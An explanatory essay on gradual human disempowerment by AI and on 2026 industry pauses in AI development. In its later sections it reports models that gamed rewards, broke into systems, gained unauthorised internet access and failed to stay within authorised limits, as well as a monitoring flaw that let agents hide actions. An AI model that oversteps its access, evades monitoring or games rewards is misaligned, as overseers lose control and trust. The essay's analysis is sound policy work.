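Norway invests its petroleum revenue in a public fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) takes this as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into assets for everyone. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which seems important and suggests that countries should set up such arrangements before AI profits dominate their revenue. But most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes, so the government still depends on them. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well, which is easier than staying generous when the government needs nobody's work.

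People can also do fairly well materially without much say in government. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens pay no income tax on their wages and get free public health care, though they can't vote out their rulers. In early 2011, after protests toppled the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of new spending, much of it on housing and pay. Fear of unrest, rather than a need for taxes, seems to have protected Saudi incomes. A government with AI surveillance and automated police would have less reason to fear unrest.

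### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Governments used to need millions of soldiers as well. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they had raised mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Countries that didn't mobilise for the First World War raised their rates much less. Giving more people the vote seemed to make little difference by itself.

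Scheve and Stasavage's explanation for this is that people thought it fair for the rich to pay more when poor men were risking their lives and factory owners were profiting from the war. With Massimiliano Onorato, they argued that railways had made mass armies practical and that guided weapons later made them unnecessary. If they are right, ordinary people lost a strong claim on the rich when armies needed fewer soldiers.

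Most of this evidence comes from the two world wars, so there are few independent cases. The benefit also lasted for some time after the need had gone. The top American tax rate was still 70 per cent in 1980, seven years after the draft ended.

A more familiar counterexample is that rich countries support pensioners and disabled people who will never hold a job. But pensioners vote, as do workers who expect to grow old, and many pensioners have working children who would object if the pensions stopped. No government has yet been able to do almost entirely without its population's work.

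### If people own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that people in general would lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make so many copies of them that their pay falls to little more than the cost of the computers. Governments could also tax whatever the systems earned.

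This doesn't help people who own very little. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits. The poorer half of the population earns 15 in wages and owns 1 per cent of the capital, roughly the share of household-owned stock that the poorer half of Americans hold. Its total income is 15.4. If automation triples production to 300 and all the income becomes profit, the poorer half's income falls to 3.

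The critic accepts that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated, but sees little reason to think that owners and political leaders would lose out too. Few companies and countries lead in AI, so their leaders could probably agree to avoid a disaster that threatened them all. The notes estimate that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is only a guess, but the distinction is useful because if a few owners prosper while everyone else loses influence, some people have overridden the ends of others.

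AI could also strengthen people's control. A voter who will never read a 900-page bill could ask a trustworthy AI adviser how the bill would affect her and what to tell her representative. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. It is difficult, though, to make sure the adviser works for the voter and not for the company that supplies it.

Defenders of the paper reply that ownership and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends can't. They add that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, for example, but he has no say in how it's spent. Critics answer that British monarchs lost their power through civil war and revolution. The history partly supports both sides, because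 Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, but no monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, and that custom took hold without another civil war.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios treat society as passive. He says Kulveit's paper describes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced, with different results in the United States, Europe and China.

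He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because people acted on it to prevent that outcome.

This is a good reason to doubt that events will go smoothly, but the examples are less reassuring than they look. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made breaking machines punishable by death. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike, largely because the studios still needed scripts from them. A studio that could produce good scripts without writers would have had much less reason to settle. Resistance will therefore probably work best while employers and governments still depend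 on the people resisting.

The 2025 paper anticipated part of Jedlička's criticism. It discusses protest and regulation, but argues that AI-equipped police could prevent unrest and that a country giving up the economic benefits of AI might fall behind its rivals. Jedlička admits that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He describes a wider range of possible futures but does not estimate how likely each one is.

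### Wages and jobs so far

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American national income as stable at about 60 per cent for over a century. But an official measure that covers only businesses outside farming fell from an average of about 64 per cent between 1947 and 2000 to about 58 per cent by 2010, and to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest on record. More than half of that fall came before 2010, so language models can't have caused most of it.

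Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of payroll records for millions of American workers. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in exposed occupations and checked official records of their pay and hours up to 2024. They found no significant effect and could rule out average changes larger than 1 per cent. AI may affect hiring before it affects people who already have jobs, which would help explain why the results differ. Both studies cover a period when AI systems were much weaker than those of late 2026.

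Optimists expect most people to move into jobs where AI makes them more productive. Rising wages would support this view for now but would not rule out disempowerment later. In a simulation based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while people are essential for some tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

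### Companies that trade with each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had described a related danger four years earlier. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, software learns to manage companies so well that those without it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade with each other, and eventually they can operate together without outside input. Critch calls them a "production web". The companies give their human workers generous retirements and sell people wonderful goods at very low prices.

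The low prices make it hard to build a legal case against the companies, because harm to consumers is the main test in American competition law. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch tells several versions of the story, and the result is the same whether software replaces managers or engineers first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition similarly keeps the production web moving toward the same result, and he warns against treating such a process as an agent. In the terms used here, the web would persist through selection without having persistence as a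 goal.

Kulveit's paper is mainly about existing institutions that lose their reasons to serve people. In Critch's story, companies form a new economy that needs neither human workers nor human customers, so a consumer boycott wouldn't stop it. His story also depends less on governments turning against their citizens. In one version, governments can't regulate the companies without losing business to other countries.

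The story doesn't explain why AI managers who do what the companies' owners want would ruin the air, since the owners need to breathe it too. When readers pressed him on this, he answered that the owners might give up control gradually. A board that checks its AI manager's decisions every week will lose business to one that doesn't, so it tells the manager to stop asking. Each board would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. That is plausible for ordinary risks, but the boards would have a much stronger reason to agree once the owners' own lives were at stake.

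In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that such a gradual loss of control would lead to human extinction, on top of the risk from other AI dangers. This was a personal judgement, and the critic who wrote notes on Kulveit's paper is far more hopeful about coordination. Critch thinks that making each AI system care about people would help but probably wouldn't be enough, and that companies also need to compete less fiercely. For that to work, someone would have to decide how much competition is tolerable, and each company would need to see that its rivals were holding back too.

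## Can AI companies stop when their stated aims require it?

In Critch's story, every board would like to slow down, but none does, because its rivals won't. The leading AI companies faced a milder version of that choice in 2026. OpenAI's mission, as stated in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic aims to make sure that its models do the world more good than harm. Either aim seems to require a company to wait if it finds that it can't yet build its next model safely.

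### Money and rivals

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. That was 77 per cent more than in 2025, and much of the spending was for AI data centres. The owners have to pay for the buildings and chips whether or not anyone uses them, so AI is acquiring momentum of the kind Hughes found in electricity.

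AI developers also depend on new investment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest initial share sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI was also expected to sell shares to the public. Growth is hard to separate from persistence for a company that pays for its next model with investors' money, because if it stopped growing, it might not be able to raise enough to stay in business.

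Investors don't always want speed, though. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would benefit the developers. Each stronger model costs far more than the last, so a less intense race could make it easier for investors to see how they would profit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with the calls to slow down. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for the chips his company sells.

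Governments compete too. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A company can pause without his permission, but it has little reason to expect a law making its rivals pause too.

### The pledge Anthropic gave up

In a policy adopted in September 2023, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of dangerous ability. According to PC Gamer, it also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

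Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show whether they would help someone make a weapon. The political climate had also turned against regulation. One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

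Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Whether a pause would backfire depends largely on how much the careful company reduces the risk from its rivals. Suppose its models add 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 6. If the careful company stops and the rival doesn't change, the total falls from 8 to 6. But if the rival had been copying the careful company's safeguards, and its own risk rises to 9 without them, the total rises from 8 to 9. Nobody knows the real numbers. Every company that considers itself more careful than the rest can argue that its own pause would backfire,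 and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that all close competitors can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when people might most want a company to stop.

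*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. Whether the company broke its word is more disputed. An Anthropic insider's personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. A critic replied to that post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that competitive pressure was an oversimplified explanation of the change but not a wrong one.

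### What stopped, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted important work later that year, though neither stopped altogether. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. It comes after pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
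|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Work resumed on 1 October |
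| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Astra 6.2 was out by late November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November | Planned for January |

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke into another company's systems. On 7 August it also said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

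OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no dollar figure but estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the large run had restarted and that the company would release Astra soon, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

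Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents involving its own models. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it improved its monitoring. Some of the riskiest training was still on hold at the end of August.

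The September pause began when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed these flaws before it resumed training. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

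The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI went further than pausing training, since it gave up a product it had planned to sell. But Mowshowitz mentioned in *AI #196* at Thanksgiving that Astra 6.2 was already out, so customers waited at most two months for a newer version.

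All this is good evidence that a company can halt some of its most valuable work for days or weeks, but much weaker evidence that one could stop for a year while its rivals carried on. The pauses may not have slowed development much overall. In November an outside group estimated that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that rate, a company that stopped for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

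### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many of the people who build these models want a way to slow down together. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank IFP, they asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research (AI systems developing better AI) through international coordination. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

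On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, also backed Amodei. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest developers as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours.

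Mark Zuckerberg did not join in. He suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a model on its own, but this does not stop a competitor from going ahead.

Courts could also treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Rules meant to stop companies from limiting supply to raise prices could therefore make it harder for them to limit something dangerous.

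In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that only legislation could bind every company. He wanted government agencies or licensed auditors to test the most powerful models, and a regulator that could block the release of a dangerous one. He also proposed an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, with limited exceptions for safety work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted, rather than argued, that AI would turn out very well if everyone did their jobs. Amodei's claim matters because someone who expects enormous benefits from AI has a reason to keep any pause short.

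Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise as safety methods improved. A company would have to prove it had reliable protections before moving to the next level. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how accurately a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that developers calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal did not specify the role of governments or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

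### Mission or self-protection?

A company might pause to prevent harm, to avoid lawsuits and scandal, or both. The incidents that preceded OpenAI's pauses in August and September gave it both reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the August pause was a legitimate effort to avoid releasing models with the wrong aims. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. A company that cared only about its own future could have made the same decision.

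The cost of a pause can help show whether a company paused to save money or to protect other people. Suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion and saves it an expected $3 billion in lawsuits and lost staff. The company would pause even if it cared only about money. If the pause cost $5 billion and saved the same amount, the company would have to value protecting other people at $2 billion or more to justify it. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the pauses of 2026 because the companies haven't published what the pauses cost or saved.

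Stops that nobody outside the company knew about are also informative, because fear of scandal can't easily explain them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April, months before its reported incidents, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. These decisions slowed the company down, but it also had commercial reasons to make them, since a model that cheats is a worse product and a company wants to protect its models from theft. The decisions suggest that publicity wasn't Anthropic's only motive, but they don't show that it put other people's interests ahead of its own.

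The strongest evidence that a company is committed to its mission would be an expensive stop that rivals did not match. Anthropic's delay to its next flagship model comes closest so far. Amodei said no incident had caused it and that the company needed a higher standard of safety before training the next generation. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and monitoring, and Anthropic was transferring more than 100 other employees. UA.News mentions no matching delay by OpenAI.

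However, Anthropic announced the delay only eleven days after its record share sale, when it had plenty of money. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The delay may not have caused the rise, since the shares also joined an MSCI index that day and a broker began recommending them, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

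The delay could also help Anthropic's case for laws that would restrict its competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to get rules that suited it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that explanation. He thinks companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry.

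Anthropic will face a harder choice in January, when it must decide whether to extend the delay. Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety, but a longer delay could begin to affect the business in the second half of 2027. If the company waits while OpenAI trains a stronger model, self-protection will be a less convincing explanation for the delay. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know whether it met the standard or lowered it, and they can establish that more easily if independent evaluators have seen the evidence.
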